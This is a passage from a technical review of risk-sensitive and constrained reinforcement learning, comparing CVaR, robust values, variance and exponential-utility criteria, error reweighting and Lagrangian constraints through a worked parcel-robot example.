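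The usual algorithms also assume that M is "rectangular", which means that the worst model can differ from one state and action to another. Robust values then satisfy a Bellman equation, but the worst case can combine bad events that never occur together. If heavy rain floods either the north road or the south road but never both, a rectangular set still includes a model in which both are flooded. Su observes that rectangular sets tend to produce overly conservative policies, with poor returns when the errors in the model are small. Su instead maximises the average return over the candidate models, weighted by how plausible each one is. Finding the best policy for that objective is NP-hard, and Su's algorithm guarantees only a local maximum.

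Robust values can produce sensible behaviour at the cliff. In *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023), the agent slips to a neighbouring square with a small probability that may vary within a range. The best policy for the expected slip probability follows the edge, while the best policy for the worst probability in the range keeps away from it. Q-learning with the paper's method learned a close match to the second policy. The agent had no reason to jump off, because most crossings succeed even in the worst model.

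*Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025) describes a test on a grid with four cliff squares, with a penalty of 0.01 for each step, a penalty of 1 for a fall and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The experiment compared the learned values with robust values calculated directly. This was possible because robust values, like ordinary ones, are well defined once the designer has fixed the set of models. They correctly measure the worst-case expected return across those models, which is a different quantity from the task value.

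### The worst fraction of outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise between the average and the worst case. It is the average return over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, usually written α, which is unrelated to the step size. Falls make up 5% of trips on the short route, so with α = 10%, the worst outcomes are half falls and half safe trips. The short route's CVaR is therefore 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 10 = −5, while the long route's is 7 for every α.

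For any α of at least 5%, the CVaR of the short route is

[ 0.05 × (−20) + (α − 0.05) × 10 ] / α = 10 − 1.5/α

The short route's CVaR is the mean, 8.5, at α = 100% and the worst outcome, −20, at α = 5%. The two routes score the same at α = 50%, and at any smaller α the robot takes the long route. Unlike Heger's criterion, CVaR depends on how likely a fall is. If the chance of a fall were 0.1%, the short route would score 9.7 at α = 10%.

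Value at risk, or VaR, is the return at the boundary of the worst fraction. At the 10% level, the short route's VaR is 10, because fewer than 10% of trips return less than that. VaR ignores how far returns fall below the boundary, so it would still be 10 if the penalty for a fall were two million. García and Fernández describe a later proposal of Heger's with the same weakness, which ignores returns so low that their probability is below some threshold. CVaR accounts for the size of the losses beyond the boundary. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) note in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that banking regulators have adopted risk measures of this kind as a standard.

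Hau and colleagues also give a second definition of CVaR that connects it with robust decision processes. An adversary may change the outcomes' probabilities but cannot multiply any probability by more than 1/α. CVaR is the lowest mean the adversary can achieve. With α = 10%, the adversary can raise the chance of a fall on the short route from 5% to 50%, which makes the route's mean −5, as before. A robot that maximises CVaR at the 10% level therefore behaves as if falls on the short route were ten times as common as they are.

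### Plans that reverse

An expected return can be computed from the expected returns of later states, because the average of several averages, with the right weights, is the overall average. A worst-case return can be computed the same way, because the minimum of several minimums is the overall minimum. CVaR can't, so an agent that uses it can choose a plan and later rank a different one higher, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

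Suppose an agent faces a coin toss. On tails it gets −10. On heads it chooses between a sure 8 and a gamble with an even chance of 20 or 6. The agent's objective is to maximize the average of the worst 75% of outcomes.

Before the toss, a plan to take the sure 8 has two equally likely outcomes, −10 and 8. The worst 75% consists of all the −10s and half of the 8s, so its average is (0.5 × (−10) + 0.25 × 8)/0.75 = −4. A plan to gamble gives −10 half the time, 6 a quarter of the time and 20 a quarter of the time. The average of its worst 75% is (0.5 × (−10) + 0.25 × 6)/0.75 = −4.67, which is lower, so the agent plans to take the sure 8.

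Once the coin has come up heads, the worst 75% of the gamble consists of all the 6s and half of the 20s. Their average is (0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 20)/0.75 = 10.67, which is higher than 8.

| Option after heads | CVaR before the toss | CVaR at the choice | Task value at the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 8 | −4 | 8 | 8 |
| Gamble on 20 or 6 | −4.67 | 10.67 | 13 |

The reversal happens because, before the toss, tails makes up two thirds of the worst 75% of outcomes, which leaves room for only the lower half of the outcomes after heads. For the gamble, that lower half is 6, which is worse than 8. Once the coin has landed heads, tails is no longer possible, so the worst 75% includes some of the 20s.

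An agent that re-evaluates its options when it reaches the choice will gamble, and it does worse by the criterion it applied before the toss. Before the toss, it would accept a loss of 0.5 to remove the gamble from its options, because it would then score −4.5 instead of −4.67.

The better action can also depend on what the agent would have received if the coin had landed the other way. Suppose that tails pays 30 instead of −10. Before the toss, the plan to take the sure 8 now scores 15.33 and the plan to gamble scores 18.67, so the agent should plan to gamble, even though the choice after heads has not changed. If the state records only that the agent faces this choice, no pair of numbers Q(s, sure 8) and Q(s, gamble) can produce the right decision in both versions of the problem.

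The objection about lost utility takes a different form in this case. The agent can keep the task values of 8 and 13 in a second table, but the ordinary table cannot represent the cautious values. Replacing task values with CVaRs in each state does not produce an agent that maximises the CVaR of its total return.

### Larger states and repeated measures

One remedy is to add the missing information to the state. Hau and colleagues write CVaR as

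CVaR(G) = max over z of { z − E[ max(z − G, 0) ] / α }

where G is the return and z is a target. For a fixed target, the agent only has to minimise the expected shortfall below it. This is an ordinary expected value, so dynamic programming works if the state includes the reward collected so far. In the coin example the best target for the whole problem is 8. After heads, the sure 8 has no shortfall, while the gamble falls short by 2 half the time, for an expected shortfall of 1. The agent therefore keeps to its plan. It does have fixed action values again, but each one now belongs to a combination of state, action, running total and target. The running total can take any value in a continuous range, and many researchers have considered the method too inefficient for practical use.

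Other researchers put a risk level in the state instead of the running total. A risk level is easier to handle because it always lies between 0 and 1. In the coin example, an agent that starts at a risk level of 75% would move to 50% after heads, because only the lower half of what follows counts towards its original objective. At 50% it compares 6 with 8 and takes the sure 8. Chow and colleagues published an algorithm of this kind in 2015, with a purported proof that it finds the best policy. Later papers adopted it for uses including motion planning for automated vehicles, but Hau and colleagues showed that it is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

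The counterexample has two starting states, each with probability 0.5, and the agent maximizes CVaR, here the average of the worst half of outcomes. In the first state, the agent can take a certain 0 or a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In the second state, it always gets 10. If it takes the 0, its worst half is all 0s, so its CVaR is 0. If it gambles, its worst half contains −50 with weight 0.4 and 10 with weight 0.6, so its CVaR is −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the algorithm computes 4.

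The error is easier to see as a game in which an adversary decides how much of the worst half of outcomes comes from each starting state. If 40% of that half comes from the first state, the agent does best with the sure 0 and scores 6. If all of it does, the agent does best with the gamble and scores 40. The adversary's best choice is 60%, which limits the agent to 4. The agent in this game picks its action after the adversary has chosen, but a real agent has to commit to a policy first, and no policy scores 4.

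Dividing the state space more finely does not remove the gap. The method correctly evaluates a fixed policy, and Hau and colleagues suggest that this is why others missed the problem. They also proved that a similar method works for VaR, and that their result does not affect algorithms that store the running total.

A different remedy is to apply CVaR afresh at every step:

Q(s, a) = CVaR[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

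This is a nested risk measure. It has a Bellman equation and fixed action values, and the agent never has a reason to abandon its plan. In the coin example with −10 for tails, the agent values the gamble at 10.67 and plans to take it. The nested value before the toss is (0.5 × (−10) + 0.25 × 10.67)/0.75 = −3.11, but the average of the worst 75% of outcomes is −4.67, as calculated earlier. Su describes nested CVaR as an inaccurate and hard-to-interpret approximation of CVaR, and proves that it can be unbounded without discounting.

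Nested CVaR can also be far too cautious for repeated decisions. If the parcel robot makes a hundred trips and the designer applies CVaR at the 10% level to the total, the short route scores about 727, because good and bad trips mostly offset each other. This beats the long route's score of 700. With nested CVaR at the same level, each trip on the short route contributes −5, for a total of −500. The scores differ because nested CVaR averages the worst tenth of outcomes on every trip, as if all hundred trips could go badly together, instead of the worst tenth of possible totals.

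Su reports that the entropic risk measure, which uses exponential utility, is the only kind of measure depending solely on the distribution of returns that gives the same result whether applied once or step by step. The related entropic value at risk (EVaR) takes the best of a family of entropic values, each corrected for the chosen risk level. In 2025, Su proved that for undiscounted tasks both measures have optimal policies that depend only on the current state, and that versions of Q-learning converge to the optimal values. Earlier work on undiscounted tasks had usually required all rewards to have the same sign. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Hau and colleagues, 2025) also covers undiscounted tasks with no fixed end.

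EVaR can be a poor approximation of CVaR at the same level when losses are rare, although Su recommends it partly as a close approximation. At the 10% level, the short route has a CVaR of −5 but an EVaR of about −16.6, so a designer who switches from CVaR to EVaR without changing the percentage may get a much more cautious robot.

### Blindness to success

Even with a suitable risk measure, an agent can fail to learn from its good outcomes. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg et al. (2022) found this problem in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly instead of choosing actions from a table of values. The standard method for CVaR runs a batch of episodes and adjusts the policy using only the worst fraction, discarding the others.

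The main example is a maze with a short path and a long path to a target worth 16 points. The agent loses 1 point per step, up to a maximum of 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short path takes a random amount from the agent, averaging 32 points. The short path has the higher mean return, but the long path has the higher CVaR at the 5% level, so the agent should learn to take the long path.

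With batches of 400 episodes, the standard method learned only from the worst 20. The agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of these were among the worst 20 because their returns were too high. In most batches, the worst 20 were all episodes in which the agent wandered without meeting the guard or reaching the target, and each had a return of −32. The method adjusts the policy according to how far each return lies below the boundary of the worst fraction. In these batches every difference was zero, so the agent stopped learning.

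Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". The agent had the experience it needed but the algorithm discarded it, whereas the robot that avoids the short route lacks the data. They proved that if a policy gives the same lowest return in more than a fraction α of episodes, the method is very likely to stay stuck. With 25% of episodes tied at the bottom, a 5% risk level and batches of 400, the probability of escaping within a million training steps is below one in ten million. Larger batches make escape even less likely. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) attributes the same weakness to the method's exclusive focus on the worst episodes.

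Their remedy first trains the agent on all episodes, then gradually narrows the selection to the worst 5%. On its own, this led the agent to take the short path, because the agent had first learned to maximise the mean. They therefore also made the guard appear more often and charge more during training, and corrected for the change when they updated the policy. With both changes, the agent could learn from successful episodes while still experiencing the danger of the short path, and it learned to take the long path.

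They also tested the method on a driving task in which the agent followed an erratic car, with a risk level of 1%. The method reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines. The standard CVaR method did worse than an agent trained to maximise expected return, even when judged by CVaR. In a third task, the agent rented servers to handle requests that occasionally surged. The risk-neutral agent normally kept four servers, and the standard CVaR agent kept eight at all times. The new method kept five and added more when a surge arrived, which gave a better CVaR than the standard method while worsening the mean less.

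The remedy requires some control over the training conditions. A designer can make guards more common in a simulated maze, or have a car practise more often at dangerous hours. It is harder to expose a delivery robot to more of the rare conditions that cause falls without also causing more falls.

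## Values that penalise variability

Worst-case values and CVaR measure an action by its bad outcomes, but a designer can instead penalise the whole spread of returns. The idea comes from finance. In 1952 Harry Markowitz proposed choosing a portfolio by weighing its average return against its variance. Later researchers extended the method from a single choice to a series of decisions.

### Subtracting the variance

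The usual form of the criterion is

E[G] − β Var(G)

where β is a penalty weight. The parcel robot's short route has a mean of 8.5 and a variance of 42.75, so it scores 8.5 − 42.75β. The long route scores 7 whatever β is. The two scores are equal at β = 1.5/42.75, or about 0.035, and for any larger β the robot takes the long route.

The right weight β depends on the unit of reward. If the designer counts reward in cents instead of euros, the mean grows by a factor of 100 and the variance by a factor of 10,000. The designer then has to divide β by 100 to keep the robot's choices the same.

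For a single trip, the penalty does little to hide the task value. It can change the ranking and lead to missing data, but calculating the variance usually requires the mean as well, so the 8.5 is lost only if the designer discards it afterwards.

The criterion causes more trouble when the agent makes several decisions in a row. Evaluating a fixed policy is still easy, because the mean of the squared return, M, obeys a Bellman equation of its own:

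M(s) = E[ r² + 2γrV(s′) + γ²M(s′) ]

The variance is then M(s) − V(s)². Sobel published formulas for this variance in 1982, but *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017) notes that Sobel's study contained no algorithm for finding the best policy.

Finding the best policy is harder because the variance of a return is not the average of the variances that remain one step later. Suppose the agent moves to a random state s′, with no reward on the way and no discounting. Then

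Var(G) = E[ Var(G | s′) ] + Var( E[G | s′] )

The first term averages the variances that remain after the move. The second measures how much the mean return varies across the possible next states. The agent cannot work out how its choice in one of those states affects the second term without knowing what it would have received in the others. A recursion that uses only what follows the current state cannot provide that information.

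### Why an agent may throw reward away

Suppose an agent scores each plan by its mean return minus β times the variance, with β = 0.3. It wins 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and it can keep or discard the winnings. A plan to keep them has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores 5 − 0.3 × 25 = −2.5. A plan to discard them always returns 0 and scores 0, so by this criterion the agent should discard the 10 if it wins.

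The agent can do better still by keeping part of the money. If it keeps an amount x, it scores x/2 − 0.075x², which reaches its maximum of 0.83 at x = 3.33. Once the coin has landed heads, however, there is no variance left, and an agent that applies the criterion again will keep all 10. As with CVaR, the agent changes its plan although nothing unexpected has happened.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, warned that an agent with large early gains may seek out losses to keep the variance small. In one of their examples, the first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the designer allows no variance in the total, the best policy chooses 1 after an early 0 and 0 after an early 1. The total is then always 1, although the agent could have averaged 1.5 by always choosing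 1.

Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, attributes such behaviour to a lack of monotonicity. A monotone criterion never ranks one option below another if the first is at least as good in every possible outcome. Mean minus variance can violate this, because improving every outcome by different amounts can increase the variance penalty by more than it increases the mean.

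The size of the waste follows from another way of writing the variance, as the smallest value of E[(G − y)²] over all targets y. The best target is the mean. For a fixed target, the agent maximises the expected value of

G − β(G − y)²

This rises with G only until G is 1/(2β) above the target. If an agent can freely discard reward, the return under its best plan therefore never exceeds its average by more than 1/(2β). In the coin example, this margin and the average under the best plan are both 1.67, so the agent keeps 3.33.

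As with CVaR, an agent with a fixed target can use dynamic programming if its state includes the running total, but the designer still has to find the right target. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that, in general, it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy achieves at least a given mean without exceeding a given variance. A fast method for deciding this would also give fast methods for a large class of problems for which nobody has found one.

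The proof uses the puzzle of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, such as 3, 5 and 8 into 3 + 5 and 8. It encodes the puzzle as a decision process in which the episode ends immediately with probability one half, with a return of 0. Otherwise, the agent visits one state for each number and chooses whether to gain or lose that amount. The variance of the return is zero only if this second branch also always returns 0. The agent must therefore choose gains and losses that cancel, such as 3 + 5 − 8, which solves the puzzle.

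The construction also works for the penalised criterion. If the signed numbers sum to S, the mean is S/2 and the variance is S²/4, so the score is S/2 − βS²/4. The score is highest when S = 1/β, and finding signs that produce a chosen sum is just as hard.

The result concerns the worst case over all possible tasks. When rewards are whole numbers of moderate size, an agent can keep the running total in its state, and an algorithm by Mannor and Tsitsiklis finds an approximate answer in reasonable time. But *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still described the problem of accumulated rewards over a fixed number of steps as lacking an efficient method, and proposed an algorithm to fill that gap.

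### Exponential utility

Howard and Matheson studied a different criterion in 1972, which also lowers the value of variable returns but never rewards waste. It values a random return at

U_θ(G) = −(1/θ) log E[ e^(−θG) ]

Here, a positive θ always makes the agent cautious, and the value approaches the mean as θ approaches zero. The sign convention varies in the literature, sometimes within one work. García and Fernández define a positive parameter as risk-averse, but their formula rewards variability when the parameter is positive.

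With θ = 0.1, the expectation for the short route is 0.95e⁻¹ + 0.05e² = 0.349 + 0.369 = 0.719. Its logarithm is −0.330, so the route is worth 3.30. The long route is still worth 7 because a guaranteed return keeps its value. The robot switches to the long route once θ exceeds about 0.046.

To see how this relates to variance, expand the exponential for small θ:

E[ e^(−θG) ] ≈ 1 − θE[G] + (θ²/2)E[G²]

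Since log(1 + x) is approximately x − x²/2, the logarithm is −θE[G] + (θ²/2)(E[G²] − (E[G])²), up to terms in θ³. Dividing by −θ gives

U_θ(G) ≈ E[G] − (θ/2) Var(G)

For small θ, exponential utility is therefore a variance penalty with β = θ/2. The formula is exact if returns follow a normal distribution. García and Fernández point out that Sato and colleagues relied on this assumption in a learning method for mean and variance, and that it fails in most situations. The approximation is poor for the short route, where it gives 8.5 − 0.05 × 42.75 = 6.36 instead of 3.30. It leaves out terms that reflect how lopsided the distribution is, with many small gains and rare large losses.

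Without discounting, this criterion has a Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = −(1/θ) log E[ e^(−θ(r + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′))) ]

Because the exponential of a sum is a product, rewards that the agent has already collected multiply the expectation for every option by the same factor, so they cannot affect the choice. The agent needs no running total of past rewards, and each action in each state has a fixed value.

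Exponential utility also has an interpretation in terms of robust control, the worst-case planning over uncertain models from the previous section. The same value equals

min over q of { E_q[G] + D(q, p)/θ }

Here p is the true distribution of outcomes, q is a distribution that an adversary may choose instead, and D is the relative entropy, which measures how far q departs from p. At θ = 0.1, the adversary raises the chance of a fall on the short route from 5% to 51%, which lowers the mean return to −5.42. The penalty for departing from p adds 8.72, which brings the value to 3.30. In CVaR, the adversary faces a fixed limit on each probability instead of a penalty. García and Fernández credit Osogami (2012) and Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) with showing that maximising exponential utility is equivalent to solving a robust decision process.

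The value of 3.30 hides the task value. The update does not calculate the mean, so the agent would need a second table for it. Missing data can also be a more serious problem than under a variance penalty. At θ = 0.1, falls account for 51% of the expectation for the short route, although they make up only 5% of trips. At θ = 1, a one-in-a-billion chance of a fall would lower the value of an otherwise safe return of 10 to 0.72, which no robot could learn by trial and error.

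The exponential also makes learning unstable. With θ = 0.1, a single return of −200 contributes e²⁰, or about 485 million, to an average in which a typical safe trip contributes 0.37. Granados and Pacheco report in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* that existing policy-gradient methods for this measure have high-variance, numerically unstable updates, which have confined earlier approaches to simple tasks.

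### Caution that fades with time

Discounting breaks the Bellman equation for exponential utility, because it shrinks later returns and the agent is less averse to small gambles than to large ones. If the agent receives a fixed reward r followed by a discounted return γG′, then

U_θ(r + γG′) = r + γU_γθ(G′)

The risk aversion that applies to the next step is γθ instead of θ. After t steps it has shrunk to γᵗθ.

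Suppose the robot makes one trip at every time step, with γ = 0.9 and θ = 0.1. On the first trip its risk aversion is 0.1, so it takes the long route. By the eighth trip its risk aversion has fallen to 0.048, still above the switching point of 0.046. On the ninth trip it is 0.043, so the robot takes the short route from then on, even though the routes are as dangerous as before. A robot that recalculated its plan on the ninth trip with the original θ would take the long route.

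*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) gives a similar example with two actions, f and g, whose mean rewards are 2 and 1.4. The best policy is to take g once and then f at every later step. Jaquette proved in 1976 that, with finitely many states, the best policy must eventually stop changing. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) studies when optimal policies settle in this way.

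With exponential utility and discounting, action values depend on time as well as on state and action, so an ordinary table Q(s, a) cannot represent them. Neuneier and Mihatsch rejected exponential utility in the late 1990s for this reason and because it lacked a model-free learning algorithm. García and Fernández mention Borkar's Q-learning variant of 2001–2002 as a notable exception to that lack, and Su's algorithms now cover undiscounted tasks, where the time index is unnecessary.

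For discounted tasks, recent theoretical work applies the same risk aversion afresh at every step:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γU_θ( maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) )

*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes that this recursive form guarantees an optimal policy that does not change with time. In exchange for having a single table, the values are no longer the exponential utility of the total discounted return. Two later papers study how much data an agent needs to find a nearly optimal policy for this form. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a simulator that the agent can query at any state and action, while *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) assumes a fixed set of past data.

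### Giving bad surprises more weight

Neuneier and Mihatsch, who worked at Siemens, left the rewards and returns alone and changed how the agent learns from its errors. They described the method in a 1998 conference paper, *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, and at greater length in 2002. The agent calculates the usual temporal-difference error

δ = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and then multiplies it by 1 − κ if it is positive and by 1 + κ if it is negative, before updating the table. With κ = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning. With κ between 0 and 1, disappointments move the estimate further than pleasant surprises of the same size. A negative κ has the opposite effect and makes the agent seek risk.

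The estimate settles where the weighted errors cancel on average. For the short route with κ = 0.5, a safe trip has an error of 10 − q and a weight of 0.5, while a fall has an error of −20 − q and a weight of 1.5. Therefore

0.95 × 0.5 × (10 − q) = 0.05 × 1.5 × (q + 20)

which gives q = 3.25/0.55 = 5.91. This is an average in which outcomes below q count three times as much as outcomes above it, so falls have a weight of 13.6% instead of 5%. Statisticians call such an average an expectile. The ordinary mean minimises the average squared error, and an expectile minimises the same quantity with different weights on errors above and below it. The robot switches to the long route when κ exceeds 0.36.

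Rearranging the condition for a single step gives

q = E[target] − κE|δ|

where the target is r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). The modified value is thus the mean minus κ times the average size of the agent's errors, which explains why García and Fernández classify the method as a weighted sum of return and risk. For the short route the average error size is 5.18, and 8.5 − 0.5 × 5.18 = 5.91.

García and Fernández applied their complaint about lost utility to two methods, including this one, and the value 5.91 on its own does fit the complaint. But the agent already calculates the unweighted error δ at every step. On the short route, those errors average +2.59, and adding this to 5.91 gives the route's average return of 8.5. In longer tasks, the discounted errors along a path add up to the actual return minus the first estimate, provided the agent always takes its highest-valued action. The agent can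 therefore learn the expected discounted sum of its unweighted errors in a second table and add it to its estimate to recover the task value of its cautious policy.

The missing data are harder to replace, and the extra weight on disappointments can make the problem worse. If κ = 0.3, the short route's correct modified value is 7.33, so the robot should prefer it. After a long run of safe trips, its estimate for that route may be close to 10. With a step size of 0.08, the first fall lowers the estimate by 0.08 × 1.3 × 30 = 3.12, to 6.88. The robot now prefers the long route and, unless it explores, never gets the data to correct the low estimate. With ordinary Q-learning, the same fall would have left the estimate at 7.6.

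Neuneier and Mihatsch showed that the modified values are well defined for every κ strictly between −1 and 1, and that tabular Q-learning converges to them under the usual conditions. Learning slows as κ approaches either limit, though larger step sizes can partly compensate. As κ approaches 1, the policy approaches the one with the best worst-case return. The designer can therefore move gradually between the two criteria, whereas Heger's algorithm optimises only for the worst case.

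Their experiments used an artificial stock market. The price stayed between 1 and 2 and tended to rise, but sudden drops were more likely at higher prices. At each step, the agent held its capital either in cash, which earned nothing, or in stocks, which gained or lost value with the price. It paid a fixed fee and a proportional fee to move from cash into stocks. The agent trained on 2,000 data points.

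- With κ = 0.3, the agent became more reluctant to buy stocks, but its policy did not change when it already owned them.
- With κ = 0.8, it also became more cautious about stocks it already owned.
- With κ = 0.9, it chose stocks in only five cases.
- In the worst-case limit it never invested, because a fall in price was always possible.

They then started the agent at a point where a crash was likely and compared 10,000 runs for each of κ = 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Higher values of κ led to fewer losses, and the positive returns did not differ significantly. This supports their claim that the method reduces losses without suppressing gains, at least in a market they designed to crash from high prices.

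Missing data was also not a problem, because Neuneier and Mihatsch assumed that the agent's trades do not affect prices. The price history therefore shows what stocks would have earned while the agent held cash. During training, the algorithm picked prices and investment states at random and updated the table for each.

The reweighting also applies at every step rather than to the total, so caution can accumulate over repeated decisions, as it does with nested CVaR. With κ = 0.5, a hundred trips have a modified value of 591 on the short route and 700 on the long route. If the designer instead took the same weighted average of the hundred-trip total, the short route would score higher, at about 820. Shen and colleagues (2014), in a paper also called *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, generalised the method by passing the errors through a utility function that can reproduce features of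 human choice.

### Good surprises and overlooked harm

A return far above the mean adds as much to the variance as one equally far below it. Suppose the robot can use a third route, past a customer who occasionally gives a large tip. This route returns 7 on 95% of trips and 37 on the other 5%. Its mean is 8.5 and its variance is 42.75, the same as for the short route. If β is 0.05, the robot ranks both the short route and the tip route below the long route, even though the tip route never returns less than the long route and sometimes returns far more.

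If the robot could refuse part of a tip, the tip route would become the best choice, with a score of 7.26. The robot would have to accept only about 10.5 points of each 30-point tip to get that score.

In some tasks, even a better-than-expected result is unwelcome. Mannor and Tsitsiklis mention a manufacturing process that deposits material on components, where the maker wants to deposit as much as possible but also wants the components to be alike. Variance is a suitable measure of that consistency, but it is a poor measure of danger, and several other measures of spread are better for that purpose.

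One is the Gini deviation, which *An Alternative to Variance* (2023) proposed for risk-averse policy-gradient methods. It is half the average distance between two independent returns:

GD(G) = ½ E|G − G*|

where G* is a second, independent draw. The variance is half the average squared distance, so the only difference is the square. On the short route, two trips differ by 30 with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, which gives a Gini deviation of 1.425. The measure is in the same unit as the reward, so changing from euros to cents does not require a new weight.

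Subtracting the Gini deviation from the mean gives the expected value of the worse of two independent trips. That value cannot fall when every outcome improves, so an agent gains nothing from waste as long as the weight on the deviation is at most 1. But at a weight of 1 the short route still scores 7.08, just above the long route. The robot switches to the long route only when the weight exceeds 1.05, where the guarantee against waste no longer holds.

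Choosing a penalty weight by analogy with variance can go wrong. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) states that the variance is always at least √3 times the Gini deviation, but this is true only of the standard deviation. For example, a variable that is 0 or 0.1 with equal probability has a variance of 0.0025 and a Gini deviation of 0.025.

The Gini deviation still cannot distinguish the short route from the tip route, but the semideviation can, because it counts only returns below the mean. It is the square root of the average squared shortfall. Penalising it with a weight of 1 makes the short route worth 2.13 and the tip route worth 7.04. Rigter lists mean-semideviation among the coherent risk measures, which satisfy monotonicity and three other consistency conditions.

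| Criterion | Short route | Tip route | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.5 | 8.5 | 7 |
| Mean − 0.05 × variance | 6.36 | 6.36 | 7 |
| Exponential utility, θ = 0.1 | 3.30 | 7.49 | 7 |
| Reweighted errors, κ = 0.5 | 5.91 | 7.52 | 7 |
| Mean − Gini deviation | 7.08 | 7.08 | 7 |
| Mean − semideviation | 2.13 | 7.04 | 7 |

Exponential utility, reweighted errors and the semideviation all rank the tip route first and the short route last, because each takes into account whether an outcome is better or worse than expected, as well as by how much.

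García and Fernández also object that a policy with little variance can still be dangerous. In Geibel and Wysotzki's grid, for example, low variance goes with a high risk of reaching an error state. The objection also applies to the measures in the table, because they depend only on the distribution of the task reward. If the reward for a trip that injures a bystander is the same as for any other trip, no penalty on the spread of returns will make the robot avoid the injury.

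## Penalties and constraints on harm

A designer who wants the robot to avoid a particular harm can count the harm itself instead of measuring the spread of returns. The simplest method subtracts a penalty λ from the reward for every fall. The short route is then worth

8.5 − 0.05λ

while the long route is still worth 7. The two are equal at λ = 30. An agent that stores only modified values then has the number 7 for both routes, although their task values are 8.5 and 7.

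The penalty weight λ sets how much expected reward the designer is willing to give up to prevent one fall, which is 30 units when λ = 30. It does not fix the number of falls. Suppose λ is 40, so the robot takes the long route and never falls. If the company then doubles its payment for every delivery but leaves the penalty unchanged, a safe trip returns 20 on the short route and 14 on the long one. The short route is now worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × (20 + 40) = 16, so the robot switches to it and falls on 5% of its trips.

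### A limit on falls

A designer who knows how many falls are acceptable can set a limit instead. Suppose that at most 2% of trips may end in a fall. The robot could always take the long route, for a return of 7, but it does better if it takes the short route with probability 0.4 on each trip. Its chance of a fall is then 0.4 × 5% = 2%, and its mean return is 0.4 × 8.5 + 0.6 × 7 = 7.6.

This is a small example of a constrained Markov decision process. Besides the reward, the environment produces a second signal, the cost, which here is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. The agent looks for the policy that

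maximises E[G] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where G is the return, C is the sum of the costs (usually discounted) and d is the limit. There may be several costs, each with its own limit. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, call a bound on expected cumulative cost the most widely adopted approach in safe reinforcement learning.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit back into a penalty, using the Lagrangian

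L(π, λ) = E[G] − λ( E[C] − d )

in which λ is a Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the agent is back to maximising reward minus a penalty. If the robot takes the short route with probability q, then

L = 7 + 1.5q − λ(0.05q − 0.02)

When λ is below 30, the best q is 1, and L is 8.5 − 0.03λ. When λ is above 30, the best q is 0, and L is 7 + 0.02λ. The multiplier that matches the limit minimizes this best value of L. It is 30, where both expressions equal 7.6, the best return the robot can achieve within the limit.

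So the multiplier gives the right return, but it does not identify the policy that earns it:

| Trips on the short route | Chance of a fall | Mean return | Value at λ = 20 | Value at λ = 30 | Value at λ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 40% | 2% | 7.6 | 7.2 | 7 | 6.8 |
| All | 5% | 8.5 | 7.5 | 7 | 6.5 |

No weight λ makes the 40% policy the only optimal one. At λ = 30 it scores the same as every other mixture of the two routes, and at any other weight one of the two pure policies scores higher.

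The trade-off curve shows the best mean return for each limit. For the parcel robot, it rises in a straight line from 7 at a limit of zero to 8.5 at a limit of 5%, and is flat after that. The slope of the curve is the multiplier. Up to 5%, it is 30, so each extra percentage point of falls adds 0.3 to the mean return. Limits of 1% and 4% therefore have the same multiplier, although the robot should take the short route on 20% of trips under the 1% limit and 80% under the 4% limit. The penalised values are also the same under both limits, so they can't be used to tell which one the designer chose.

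A penalty can also fail to select a deterministic policy. Suppose a third route has a 2% chance of a fall and a mean return of 7.4, making it the best single route within the 2% limit. It beats the short route only if λ is above 36.7, and the long route only if λ is below 20. No weight meets both conditions, because the third route's point lies below the straight line between the points for the other two. If its mean return were 7.8, any weight between 23.3 and 40 would select it.

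### Why the right multiplier is not enough

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by Csaba Szepesvári, explains these ties in general terms. Once λ is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary decision process, which always has an optimal policy that does not randomise. If the constrained problem requires a random choice, the penalised problem must therefore have several optimal policies, and an agent that solves it may find the wrong one.

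Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each option a third of the time, Alice's average winnings are the same whatever she does. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and beat her. Similarly, at λ = 30 every mixture of routes scores the same for the robot. But always taking the short route breaks the limit, so the multiplier should rise, while always taking the long route leaves some of the limit unused, so the multiplier should fall. The multiplier should stay at 30 only if the robot uses the 40% mixture.

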